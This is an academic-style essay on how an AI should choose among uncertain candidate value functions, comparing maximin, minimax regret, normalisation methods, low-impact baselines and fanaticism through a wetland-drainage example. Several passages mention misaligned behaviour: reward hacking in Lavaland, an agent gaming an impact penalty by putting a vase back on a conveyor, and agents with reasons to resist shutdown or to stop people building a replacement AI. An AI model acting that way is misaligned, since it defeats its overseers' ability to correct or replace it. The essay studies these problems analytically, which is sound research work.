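This also lets a very improbable candidate control the decision. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) objects to expected value because theories that assign very high stakes to most situations can dominate the calculation. Minimax regret has the same problem because it ignores probabilities, so a large enough scale gives a candidate control however improbable it is.

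### Inverse Reward Design and Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into the zero-point problem in 2017 with Inverse Reward Design, their method of inferring what the engineer Alice wants from the reward she wrote. To compute the probabilities exactly, the robot would have to work out how well every other reward she might have written would perform, so they use two approximations. One compares her reward with a random sample of alternatives. The other treats her reward as if she had demonstrated the resulting behaviour $\beta$ times in the training environment, so a better designer counts as having given more demonstrations.

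In the formula, $\beta$ and the true weights appear only as a product, so doubling every weight and halving $\beta$ would leave the predicted written rewards unchanged. The scale of each candidate therefore depends on an assumption about how good a designer Alice is. For lava, which she never considered, the scale comes entirely from the prior.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method in Lavaland, a grid-world version of Alice's problem. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps added 5 per cent lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a lava sensor that was never active in training. Another version had two sensors whose readings always matched in training, but on lava one gave the reading for grass and the other gave the reading for a target. This second version was a small model of reward hacking, in which a system collects the measured reward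 without achieving what the reward stood for.

In the two harder versions, the robot received 50 noisy numbers for each cell instead of terrain labels. Alice's reward came either from a regression on those numbers or from a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and targets. The robot that treated her reward as evidence entered lava substantially less often than one that took it literally, although both did worse with the classifier's reward.

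The caution came from the planner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sampled a set of possible weights $w_i$ and chose the path with the best worst case:

$$\max_\xi \min_i \big[w_i^\top \phi(\xi) - c_i\big]$$

where $c_i$ is the value of some reference point under candidate $i$. They also tried taking the worst candidate separately at each time step. That is more pessimistic, but it turned out to be substantially more robust. They suspect the reason was their approximate sampling. With a separate minimum at each step, it is enough for some sampled candidate to rate lava badly, whereas the whole-path version needs a single candidate that captures the worst case for every kind of terrain at once.

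Their appendix explains why the formula needs $c_i$. Suppose the robot must choose between two actions with feature lists $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$. Subtracting $\phi_2$ from both lists changes no candidate's preferences, but it gives the second action a value of 0 under every candidate. Unless every candidate prefers the first action, its worst case is then negative and the robot takes the second. Subtracting $\phi_1$ instead would favour the first action in the same way. The same happens in the wetland example, where no option is better than another under both candidates, so maximin picks whichever option has a value of 0 under both.

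The inference step doesn't depend on the zero point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that shifting the training features by a constant leaves the probabilities of the candidates unchanged. The zero point matters only when a worst-case rule uses those candidates to choose a path.

They compared three reference points:

- **The initial state.** Every candidate gives the starting position a value of 0, so the robot tries to stay where it is when the candidates disagree widely.
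- **Training feature counts.** The zero is the average behaviour that Alice's reward produced in training, so the robot falls back on imitating that behaviour.
- **Other trajectories.** Here $c_i = \log \int \exp(w_i^\top \phi(\xi))\, d\xi$, which compares a path with all the paths the robot could have taken.

The last of these is close to minimax regret, which is maximin with each candidate value function's zero set at the value of its own best option. Replacing the integral with a sum over the three wetland options gives worst scores of about −6.3 for full drainage, −4.0 for partial drainage and −10.0 for leaving the wetland alone. These are almost the same as the largest regrets of 6, 4 and 10 with the signs reversed. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is close to the largest exponent when one term is much larger than the others, so the reference point is roughly the value of the best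 option.

Training feature counts worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to their test maps being similar to the training maps, so the robot could usually find a path like those it had taken in training. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. They made this comparison to pick a planner before the main experiment, so it is weak evidence for a general recommendation.

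They admit that risk-averse planning has a more basic limitation, since it also makes the robot avoid good things it hasn't seen before, "like a giant pot of gold". If the sampled weights for an unfamiliar object range from very bad to very good, the worst case is very bad whether the object is lava or gold.

In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) later combined the method with questions to a person and found the same problem, calling it "blindness to success". When the planner took the worst of 100 sampled rewards, or heavily penalised variance across samples, the robot tended to stay near its starting point. A light variance penalty gave the best results of the four settings tested.

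Penalising variance doesn't remove the dependence on the zero point. If the wetland agent maximises expected value minus the variance across candidates, it makes the same switches as it would under maximin. It leaves the wetland alone with the original numbers, partly drains it when W is raised by 7, and fully drains it when W is raised by 20.

### Measuring from a demonstrator

Using an actual policy as the reference removes the arbitrary constant, because adding a constant to a candidate value function raises the values of the policy and the reference equally. But the designer then has to choose the reference policy, and that choice can matter a lot.

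In an example from *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020), a robot doesn't know the rewards for stepping on the white and red cells of a grid. It watches one demonstration, in which the demonstrator walks only on white cells. The robot then draws 2,000 candidate reward functions that fit the demonstration reasonably well and maximises its average result over the worst 5 per cent of them, a milder criterion than maximin.

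When the robot measures absolute reward, it takes a shortcut through one red cell. Many of the worst candidates also penalise white cells heavily, so a shorter route reduces the total penalty under them. When the robot measures its reward relative to the demonstrator's, it avoids red entirely. Candidates that penalise both colours heavily matter less, because the demonstrator also incurs the penalty for white cells, and the main remaining risk is that red is much worse than white. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) describes the general effect, which is that measuring reward relative to the demonstrator's makes it riskier to explore places the demonstrator never visited.

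Which behaviour is better depends on why the demonstrator avoided red. If the demonstrator did so on purpose, the relative measure reflects a preference that the absolute one misses. If there just happened to be no red cells on the demonstrator's route, the robot is taking an unnecessary detour.

### Putting the candidates on a common scale

A reference point fixes the zero but leaves the unit open. Philosophers have worked on choosing the unit because they face the same problem with rival moral theories. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, study methods that rescale the value functions to make some statistic equal across them. Range normalisation equalises the gap between the best and worst options, variance normalisation equalises the variance, and mean-max normalisation equalises the gap between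 the best option and the average.

The table applies each method to the wetland example, weighting the three options equally. Maximin also needs a zero point. Range normalisation sets it at the value of each candidate's worst option, and the other two methods set it at the candidate's average value across the three options.

| Method | W multiplied by (relative to F) | Expected value | Maximin | Minimax regret |
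|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero at the status quo, scale unchanged | 1 | Drain fully | Leave | Drain partly |
| Range | 1.67 | Drain fully | Drain partly | Drain partly |
| Variance | 1.57 | Drain fully | Drain partly | Drain partly |
| Mean-max | 2 | Drain fully | Drain partly | Drain partly |

Setting the status quo to zero assumes that doing nothing is equally good under every candidate, and it makes maximin tend to favour inaction. The other three methods agree here. They would also give the same results if we first multiplied the W values by 20, since normalising removes that factor. This is useful if the factor came from an arbitrary choice of units, but it discards important information if people really do care 20 times as much about the herons.

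Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend normalisation by a principle of "equal say", under which theories with equal probability should have equal influence on decisions. They consider the objection that some theories have higher stakes than others, and that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly. This objection seems strong when an AI has several hypotheses about one person's values. Equal say is more natural when the value functions represent groups of residents, who can reasonably complain if their concerns count for less because of a choice of units.

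Range normalisation is the simplest method, but it considers only the two extreme options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine Sophie, who is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the remaining 1 per cent to an absolutist theory that sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. Equalising the ranges makes a lie as bad under the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the utilitarian one. Sophie then shouldn't lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, even if her confidence in absolutism falls to 0.000001 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* also points out that a theory with no upper or lower limit has no range to equalise.

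A limit on the reward is a weaker assumption than range normalisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the true reward lies between −1 and 1. This stops any candidate value function from assigning enormous stakes, but one could use the whole interval and another only a hundredth of it.

**Mean-max** normalisation has a more intuitive motivation. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong observes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about his earlier work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, that an agent's job is in a sense to move the outcome from random to best. Mean-max makes that improvement equal for every value function. But it treats a function differently from its upside-down version. A function with a few terrible options and many good ones has an average close to its maximum, so the method stretches it, while it compresses the upside-down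 version. W has the first shape, which is why its multiplier in the table is highest for mean-max.

The method also depends on how the designer lists the options. Suppose the list for the wetland contains both "leave it" and "leave it and file the report", which both candidates value equally. The mean-max multiplier for W then rises from 2 to 3.43, which is enough to change the expected-value choice from full to partial drainage. Armstrong shows that duplicates can also affect variance normalisation, but never range normalisation.

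Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer **variance** normalisation. They measure a theory's influence by its distance from a uniform theory, which gives every option the same value and so has no influence. With Euclidean distance, this measure is proportional to the standard deviation, so theories have equal influence when their variances are equal. Another measure, from voting theory, is the expected gain, by the theory's own standard, from a tiny increase in its probability. Equalising this measure also leads to equal variance, given some assumptions about ignorance of the other theories.

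Both arguments depend on choices that could be made differently. If distance means the largest deviation on any single option, giving each value function equal say leads back to range normalisation. Armstrong objects that variance normalisation can give different results when the agent learns something irrelevant to every candidate value function, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal. In his comparison, the range method has the best formal properties, although he calls it the "dumbest" of the group.

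Using variance also requires deciding which options to count and how heavily. Counting only the options available now is easy, but it leads to cycles. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove this with three theories that have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. From best to worst, the first theory ranks three options C, B, A; the second ranks them A, C, B; and the third ranks them B, A, C. When only two options are available, any such method adds up the probabilities of the theories that favour each option. The agent therefore chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C.

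They avoid cycles by counting all the options the agent might ever face, weighted by how likely it originally thought it was to face each one. According to the encyclopedia entry, it is doubtful that anyone can choose those weights in a principled way. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that their version would be hard to use, but say they are describing which choices are right, not giving a procedure for finding them. This is of limited help to someone building an AI, because the AI needs a procedure.

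Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) use a form of variance normalisation in AI training. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, they train a policy against the worst reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy reward. They give every candidate reward function mean 0 and variance 1 over the situations an existing reference policy visits. The reference policy supplies the weights that the philosophers had trouble choosing, and it has a value of 0 under every candidate.

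Liu and colleagues show that the choice of mean and variance doesn't affect which policy is best. This holds because all the candidate rewards have the same mean and variance, so the set can't include two rewards that differ only in their stakes. In several simulated tasks, including traffic control and pandemic response, their policies achieved better worst-case results than an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy. These results are measured on the same normalised scale, so the comparison doesn't test whether the scale is right.

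### Finding common ground

Another approach is to find something to which the candidates give the same value. If one theory values only welfare and another values welfare and beauty, it seems natural to give a unit of welfare the same value under both. That sets the scale for everything else. The approach should suit many AI systems, whose candidates are often different weightings of the same features. For the wetland, F and W might give the same value to an extra day's wages for a resident, and the rest of the table could then be expressed in wages.

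But the point at which two theories are set to agree can decide the outcome. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, with average utilitarianism. If the two are set to agree about worlds with one inhabitant, the total view determines almost every real decision that affects population size, because its stakes are far larger in a world of billions. If they are set to agree about worlds with $10^{100}$ inhabitants, the average view does instead. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, holds that every general account of such comparisons has apparently fatal flaws, and proposes comparing only moral theories that share strong enough principles.

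In a comment on Armstrong's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested giving a dollar the same value under every theory. He acknowledged that a theory under which money hardly matters would have to be scaled up enormously. Using a broad basket of resources instead of a dollar would reduce the problem. He thought the approach was sensible for an AI learning people's values, but not for moral uncertainty.

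Makins would set the scale by how much the person choosing would desire each option if the theory were true, rather than by how much value the theory assigns to it. An AI that is supposed to have no goals except people's own would have to ask people what they would desire. It could ask residents how much farmland they would give up to keep the herons if W were right, and use the answers to set the scale of W, but residents who knew this would have a reason to exaggerate.

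## When does the agent leave things as they are?

A natural way to set up maximin is to give the status quo a value of 0 under every candidate. The agent can then secure a worst case of 0 by doing nothing, so it has a reason to do something else only if that is worth more than 0 under every candidate. An option that gains under some candidates and changes nothing under the others only ties with doing nothing. This is status-quo bias in a strict sense, because no gain under one candidate can make up for even a small loss under another.

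Suppose full drainage of the wetland were worth a million under F instead of 10.

| Option | F | W | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain fully | 1,000,000 | −6 | −6 | 6 |
| Drain partly | 6 | −1 | −1 | 999,994 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

A maximin agent still leaves the wetland alone, because full drainage is worth −6 under W. A minimax-regret agent, which chose partial drainage with the original numbers, now drains fully, or does so with a probability above 99.999 per cent if it can randomise. An expected-value agent also drains fully, unless it gives F a probability below about six in a million.

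By the minimax theorem, even a maximin agent that can randomise has no reason to act if doing nothing has the highest expected value under at least one prior. For the wetland, any prior that gives F a probability of at most 1/7 meets this condition, and it doesn't matter that nobody holds such a prior.

The units of the candidate value functions can affect which action the agent takes but not whether it acts, since multiplying a value function by a positive number can't turn a gain into a loss.

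### Taylor's low-impact agent

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor saw a use for this bias in low-impact AI, meaning AI that does its job without disturbing much else. Designers may be unable to say which disturbances matter but still be able to name a set of value functions that includes the right one. Taylor's rule is

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{v \in \mathcal{V}}\ \mathbb{E}[v(X) \mid O; \pi]$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the hypothesis set, $X$ is the outcome, and $O$ is a body of observations that identifies which world the AI is in. Every $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$ assigns 0 to what the AI expects to happen if it shuts down. So if the right value function is in $\mathcal{V}$, the AI's policy is at least as good in expectation as shutting down.

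The observations prevent a kind of trade between possible worlds. Without them, the AI could sacrifice the herons here because it would have sacrificed crops for herons if it had been in a different valley. Each candidate would gain on average, but the herons in the actual valley would be gone. Taylor concludes that the AI needs all the information its designers have, and concedes that nobody can write all of that down. The AI also has to estimate what would happen without it, which depends on hard questions such as whether people would later build a better AI.

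The guarantee concerns expected values, so it allows a plan with an even chance of +10 and −9 under W. It also puts no limit on the size of the changes. Disagreement among the candidates keeps the AI's impact low, so if rebuilding the whole valley is a gain under every candidate, the AI rebuilds it.

Too much disagreement among the value functions leaves a maximin agent with no reason to act. If the set contains both $v$ and $-v$, whatever raises one lowers the other, so no policy has a worst case above 0 and shutting down is always optimal. This can also happen without exact opposites, as with F and W.

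Taylor therefore considers adding a main goal $u$ with a small weight $\varepsilon$. Leaving out the conditioning, the AI maximises

$$\varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}[u(X)] + \min_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}[v(X)]$$

The AI can still shut down, so the loss under any candidate can't exceed $\varepsilon$ times the gain in $u$. If the main goal for the wetland is F, the AI leaves it alone when $\varepsilon$ is below 1/6, drains it partly when $\varepsilon$ is between 1/6 and 5/4, and drains it fully when $\varepsilon$ is above 5/4. The weight $\varepsilon$ is an exchange rate between the main goal and the worst-placed candidate, so it brings back the problem of units.

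The added term also makes the AI harder to switch off. If it has lowered some candidates' values in pursuit of $u$ and then learns that $u$ was a mistake, its best next step may be to repair the lowest of those values instead of shutting down. Taylor thought this could be quite dangerous.

A commenter on the proposal also worried that the set might contain a mistaken value function, which people would later notice and leave out of a new AI. The first AI might then try to prevent them from building the new one. Taylor replied that the status quo already includes people building that AI. Preventing this would be a loss by the new AI's values, so the first AI would not do it if those values were in its set. The reply depends mostly on that condition, and the values may not be in the set, since people often discover a mistake by thinking of something they had left out.

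The other worry was that a candidate with much lower values than the rest would take up all of the AI's effort. Taylor answered that setting the status quo to 0 mostly prevents this, but a candidate that is hard to raise above 0 will still take more than its share. Harsanyi gives a medical version of this problem in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*. A doctor has two pneumonia patients, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer, and enough antibiotic for only one of them. Under maximin across people, the doctor gives the drug to the cancer patient, who gains a few months, and the otherwise healthy patient dies. The comments on Taylor's proposal include softer rules, such as one that is close to averaging while the AI has few resources and approaches maximin as it gains more.

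### Keeping the policy already in use

Much the same rule appears in work on replacing a policy that a business or hospital already uses. Managers there want a guarantee that the new policy will do no worse. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, choose the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the current one, $\pi_B$:

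$$\max_\pi \min_{\xi} \big[\rho(\pi,\xi) - \rho(\pi_B,\xi)\big]$$

where $\rho(\pi,\xi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ if the world works as model $\xi$ describes. Their uncertainty is about the world, but candidate value functions could take the place of the models. Since the current policy scores 0 against itself, the solution is never worse than it under any model in the set.

A common test accepts a new policy only if its most pessimistic estimate beats the old policy's most optimistic one. When uncertainty is large, that test can reject even the current policy as a replacement for itself. Taking the difference between the two policies' estimated values under one model at a time avoids this problem.

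Their agent can also improve on the old policy in states where the model is accurate and keep to it elsewhere. For the wetland, that would mean draining the fields where no birds nest and leaving the reed beds alone. Randomising can help too, as it did with the two doors. In one of their examples, no single action guarantees a gain over the old policy, but tossing a coin to choose between two actions does.

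*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses records of past treatment to decide whom to treat in future, for example with job training. People who signed up for training may have been more motivated than those who didn't, and the records don't show motivation. So the data give only a range for the effect of training, and the range widens as the analyst allows for more hidden bias. The paper proves that maximising the worst-case improvement over treating nobody means treating a person only if the lowest possible effect is above zero. An agent following this rule keeps the baseline of no treatment for anyone whom training might either help or harm.

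Suppose a person's outcome would be between 4 and 9 with training and between 3 and 6 without it. The effect of training is then between −2 and 6, so an agent that applies maximin to the effect doesn't train this person. Maximin applied to the outcomes would choose training, because 4 is more than 3. Jin and colleagues also study this version and find it less conservative. The bias toward the status quo therefore comes from measuring everything against the status quo, not from pessimism alone. Their formula also accepts any baseline. If current practice were to train everybody, the same range of −2 to 6 would keep this person in training.

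In data from a large American job-training study, a standard method that assumes no hidden bias recommended training for nearly everyone. As Jin and colleagues allowed for more hidden bias, their method narrowed the recommendation to groups with more education but low previous earnings.

### Bewley's inertia

The economist Truman Bewley reached a similar conclusion without using maximin. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002), which he first circulated in 1986, drops the usual assumption that a person can rank any two options. Bewley's decision maker has a set of probability distributions and prefers one option to another only if its expected value is higher under all of them. That leaves many pairs of options unranked, so Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that the decision maker stays with the status quo unless they prefer an alternative.

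Bewley was writing about unknown facts, but his idea also applies to uncertainty about values if the agent makes a change only when its candidate value functions agree on it. In the wetland example, F and W disagree about every pair of options, so an agent with Bewley's preferences keeps whichever option it starts with.

An agent following Bewley's theory leaves the status quo in the same circumstances as a maximin agent that gives the status quo a value of 0, but it may choose a different alternative. Suppose one alternative is worth 1 under F and 9 under W, and another is worth 2 under both. Maximin selects the second. Bewley's theory allows either, and he accepts that it often can't predict a choice. In return, the agent never has to compare a point under F with a point under W, so it needs no common scale.

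Bewley also defines the status quo differently. In his main version, it is what the person was already planning to do when an unexpected alternative came up, and once the person accepts an alternative, that becomes the new status quo. For example, an AI might first set up a bird reserve, worth 1 under F and 5 under W, and then get the chance to drain part of the wetland as well. Together the two projects are worth 7 under F and 4 under W. A maximin agent that still measures from the original state drains the land, because its worst case rises from 1 to 4. Bewley's agent measures from the reserve and refuses, because drainage would lower the value under W from 5 to 4.

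Bewley calls inertia "an extra assumption which is consistent with rationality" and says it would be equally rational to choose an alternative the person can't rank against the status quo. He finds some practical merit in inertia because it spares people from constantly changing their plans. But a designer who wants to build an AI that keeps the status quo needs a reason beyond incomplete preferences.

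### What counts as the status quo?

Taylor uses shutting down as the baseline, Petrik and colleagues use current practice, and Bewley uses existing plans. These baselines can differ a great deal. If the authority has already hired a contractor to drain the wetland, shutting down the AI leads to a drained wetland, while current practice might mean either the drainage contract or the wetland as it is now.

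Researchers have examined the choice of baseline most closely for *impact penalties*, which subtract from an agent's reward in proportion to how far it moves the world from that baseline. *Low impact agency* (2023) explains that if the baseline is the state of the world when the agent started up, the agent has an incentive to undo changes that people and natural processes have made since. For example, it might fill in ditches that farmers have dug.

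Using the expected course of events without the agent avoids this, but creates a different problem. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Because the vase would have broken without the agent, the agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to reduce the penalty.

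One remedy is to recompute the baseline at every step as what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. The agent then has no reason to put the vase back, but it may also leave other things undone. If it opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind would later knock over a vase inside, it is penalized as soon as it opens the door. Closing the door doesn't remove the penalty, so the agent has no incentive to close it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes going back to the earlier baseline and rewarding every state in which the vase is intact. Lindner and colleagues reply that some tasks have no clear end state, and that an agent that keeps receiving rewards after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off.

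Taylor's rule handles the conveyor belt better than an impact penalty does. It measures value from the baseline but doesn't reward closeness to it, so if every candidate prefers an intact vase, the agent leaves it off the belt. However, Lindner and colleagues expect the pull towards inaction to grow as agents get better at predicting the detailed consequences of their actions, and Taylor's rule is more exposed to this problem than an impact penalty is. A maximin agent rejects an action if it foresees a loss of even a thousandth of a point under one candidate, and a cruder agent would miss a loss that small.

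### When doing nothing does harm

All of these baselines assume that inaction is reasonably safe. That is true of a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues point out that an AI driving on a motorway will probably crash if it does nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) notes that such an agent is not penalized for harm that inaction would also have caused. It suggests "following the road" as a better baseline for a car, but says it is hard to define an equivalent for every task.

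A harmful baseline can make a maximin agent reckless. Suppose the AI also runs the valley's sluice gates, and shutting it down would cause a flood worth −20 under F and −50 under W. Taylor's rule sets the value of the flood to 0:

| Option | F, measured from the flood | W, measured from the flood | Worst value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain fully | 30 | 44 | 30 |
| Drain partly | 26 | 49 | 26 |
| Leave the wetland, run the gates | 20 | 50 | 20 |
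| Shut down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent now drains the wetland fully. The guarantee still holds, since full drainage is far better than a flood under both candidates, but it no longer protects the herons. Minimax regret still selects partial drainage, because adding a bad option doesn't change the best option under either candidate.

Doctors face a similar choice when a patient is at risk of an illness. Aggressive treatment has side effects, while surveillance risks letting the illness develop. Manski uses this case to argue that choosing well requires weighing the size of both harms. But a common practice in clinical trials is to keep the established treatment unless a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the new one is no different. By convention, the test allows a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting that hypothesis, but a 10 to 20 per cent chance of missing a real difference. Manski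 sees no reason why a clinician who cares about patients should accept more of one error than of the other, or should ignore how much harm each error does. He recommends minimax regret instead.

### What regret offers in its place

Consider a choice between doing nothing, worth 0 under both candidates, and an action that gains $G$ under one candidate and loses $L$ under the other. Doing nothing has a largest regret of $G$ and acting has a largest regret of $L$. The three rules then give:

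| Rule | When the agent acts |
|---|---|
| Maximin | Never |
| Minimax regret, one option outright | If $G > L$ |
| Minimax regret, randomised | With probability $G/(G+L)$ |
| Expected value, probability $p$ of the gain | If $pG > (1-p)L$ |

Minimax regret weighs a missed gain the same as an equal loss, so it gives the status quo no special treatment. When the agent has to pick one option outright, minimax regret leads to the same choice here as expected value at even odds. Jin and colleagues compare their rule with an earlier one that works this way. When the sign of an effect is unknown, the earlier rule is to treat a person if the largest possible benefit exceeds the largest possible harm.

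A minimax-regret agent sometimes does harm under a candidate that might be right. Partial drainage loses a point under W, so if W is right, the agent leaves things worse than if nobody had switched it on. It accepts that loss to avoid giving up 10 points under F.

Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, apply the randomised rule to a Colombian college subsidy. They ask whether the government should raise the ability score that students need to qualify. Under their loosest assumptions and for the largest increase, the best estimate is that the change would lose about 6,359 dollars per affected student, but the true effect could be anywhere from a gain of 5,878 dollars to a loss of 18,596. Despite the estimated loss, an agent using minimax regret would raise the threshold with a probability of 0.24, which is the possible gain divided by the sum of the possible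 gain and loss. An agent that maximised the worst-case improvement would keep the existing threshold.

In five of their nine cases, minimax regret also keeps the threshold with certainty. But Qiu and Stoye show that if the possible bias is less than about 1.25 times the standard error of the estimate, minimax regret adopts any change whose estimated effect is positive, just as it would if there were no bias.

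### Two kinds of caution

Harsanyi objects to maximin with the example of someone in New York who has two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash. Maximin selects the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job would be. By the same reasoning, Harsanyi says, nobody could cross a street or get married. He attributes this to a failure of continuity. If the probability of a crash were exactly zero, Chicago would be the obvious choice, but under maximin any positive probability makes it the wrong one.

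The same objection applies to minimax regret, which takes account of missed gains but, like maximin, ignores probabilities. If the New York job is worth 2, the Chicago job 10 and death −1,000, the largest possible regret is 8 for staying in New York and 1,002 for flying. An agent choosing outright would stay, whatever the airline's safety record. Harsanyi wrote of paradoxes that affect "the maximin principle and all its relatives".

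How much this matters for values depends on whether the agent has probabilities worth using. Airlines publish accident statistics, but a designer may have no evidence that separates F from W, and might reasonably refuse to decide what happens to the herons using an invented probability of 0.8. Harsanyi would not have accepted that defence. He allowed that maximin sometimes leads to sensible choices, but only when their expected value is about as high as the best available. If the probability of F is 0.2, leaving the wetland alone has an expected value only 0.4 points below that of partial drainage, so he could accept it, but at 0.8 the difference is 6.8 points.

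The better argument for maximin's kind of caution is that the status quo contains information. Lindner and colleagues cite the observation that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large unplanned change is more likely to hurt than to help. An AI that knows little about what people want therefore has some reason to trust what they have already built or left alone. This supports a presumption against change, but not a veto. An expected-value agent could also use the same evidence to adjust its prior. The argument is weaker when the status quo is a disease or an approaching flood.

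The caution of minimax regret makes more sense where failing to help is itself a serious failure, as it is for a doctor. It does little to reassure people who mainly fear what an AI might do to them. For example, if full drainage were worth 1,000,000 under F and −900,000 under W, an agent minimising regret would fully drain the wetland, or do so with a probability of about 0.53 if it could randomise.

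A designer could combine the two by minimising regret only among options that lose no more than a fixed amount under any candidate. With a limit of one point, an agent that must pick one option outright partly drains the wetland, as it would under ordinary minimax regret. It still drains only part of the wetland when full drainage is worth a million points under F, and so gives up 999,994 points if F is right.

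## What happens when a value function is added to the set or left out?

The wetland AI has so far considered only F and W, but people in a valley might want other things. The table adds one candidate at a time and lists its values for full drainage, partial drainage and leaving the wetland alone, in that order. The gloomy and flood-safety candidates each have a probability of 0.01, and the sacred-wetland candidate has a probability of one in a million. F and W split the remaining probability four to one, as before. The AI picks one option outright.

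| Added candidate | Its values | Expected value | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | Drain fully | Leave | Drain partly |
| Gloomy | −100, −100, −99 | Drain fully | Leave | Drain partly |
| Flood safety | 0, −10, −50 | Drain fully | Drain fully | Drain fully |
| Sacred wetland | −1 billion, −1 billion, 0 | Leave | Leave | Leave |

Under the gloomy candidate, the valley is ruined whatever the AI does, but very slightly less so if it leaves the wetland alone. Every option now has its lowest value under this candidate, so F and W no longer affect what maximin chooses. The choice stays the same, but only because leaving the wetland alone scores one point higher than the other options under the gloomy candidate. If full drainage had the extra point instead (−99, −100, −100), a maximin agent would drain the whole wetland. The candidate adds at most one point of regret to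 any option, so it doesn't change the minimax regret choice. An expected-value agent would still drain the whole wetland unless the gloomy candidate's probability exceeded about 87 per cent.

Adding the flood-safety candidate makes both worst-case rules switch to full drainage, because the worst values become −6, −10 and −50 and the largest regrets become 6, 10 and 50. (If the agent can randomise, it drains fully with probability 0.6 under either rule and partly otherwise.) The effect would be the same even if the candidate's probability were one in a billion. By comparison, an expected-value agent that considers W nine times as likely as F leaves the wetland alone until the candidate's probability passes about 0.7 per cent, and drains it fully only above 29 per cent.

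How maximin's choice changes here when a value function is added or left out depends on the zero point. If the designer gives the status quo a value of 0 under every candidate value function, the flood safety values become 50, 40 and 0, and a maximin agent still leaves the wetland alone.

### Fanaticism

Any drainage is a catastrophe under the sacred-wetland candidate. Even at a probability of one in a million, this candidate lowers the expected value of both kinds of drainage by 1,000 points, so the expected-value agent leaves the wetland alone. The agent would resume draining only if the candidate's probability fell below about seven in a billion. Philosophers use the term *fanaticism* for this problem, in which a tiny probability of an extreme loss determines the choice.

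*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* formally defines fanaticism. A rule is $k$-fanatical if, for any starting set of candidates and options, someone could add candidates with a total probability of at most $k$ that determine the ranking by themselves, even though the other candidates alone would give a different one. A rule is *Pascalian* if this holds for every positive $k$, however small. The paper proves that expected value and maximin are Pascalian. Minimax regret is too, because a new candidate can always have larger regrets than all the existing ones.

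Adding a candidate can change maximin's choice only if the candidate gives some option a lower value than every other candidate does. Suppose the extra candidate gave partial drainage a value of a billion and the other options 0. Expected value and minimax regret would both choose partial drainage, but maximin would still leave the wetland alone.

The paper also proposes two less fanatical rules. A *trimmed mean* drops the lowest and highest evaluations of each option, up to a total probability of $k$ at each end, and averages the rest. Trimming 10 per cent removes the sacred-wetland candidate, so the agent again chooses full drainage, although candidates with a total probability above 10 per cent could still dominate. With a *weighted median*, no group of candidates with less than half the probability can dominate, but a candidate with more than half determines the result alone. With F at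 0.8, the agent would drain the wetland even if W rated drainage at minus a million.

Another remedy is to bound every candidate's values. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, objects that some serious moral theories are unbounded, such as one that counts each additional happy life as much as the last. A bounded version would be a second theory, and the unbounded one would remain. Range normalisation would also work, since the sacred-wetland candidate would then contribute about a hundred-thousandth of a point, but Baker thinks it unacceptable to ignore real differences in stakes.

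Finding a better common scale doesn't remove the problem either. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, assume that the agent and all its theories rank gambles by expected utility, and that the agent goes along with any preference its theories share. A theorem of Harsanyi's then implies that the agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' own:

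$$u = \alpha_1 u_1 + \alpha_2 u_2 + \dots + \alpha_n u_n, \qquad \alpha_i > 0$$

If one $u_i$ has no upper limit, then neither does $u$, except in unusual cases where theories cancel out. The agent will therefore give up any sure gain for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and it happens however little credence the agent has in the unbounded theory.

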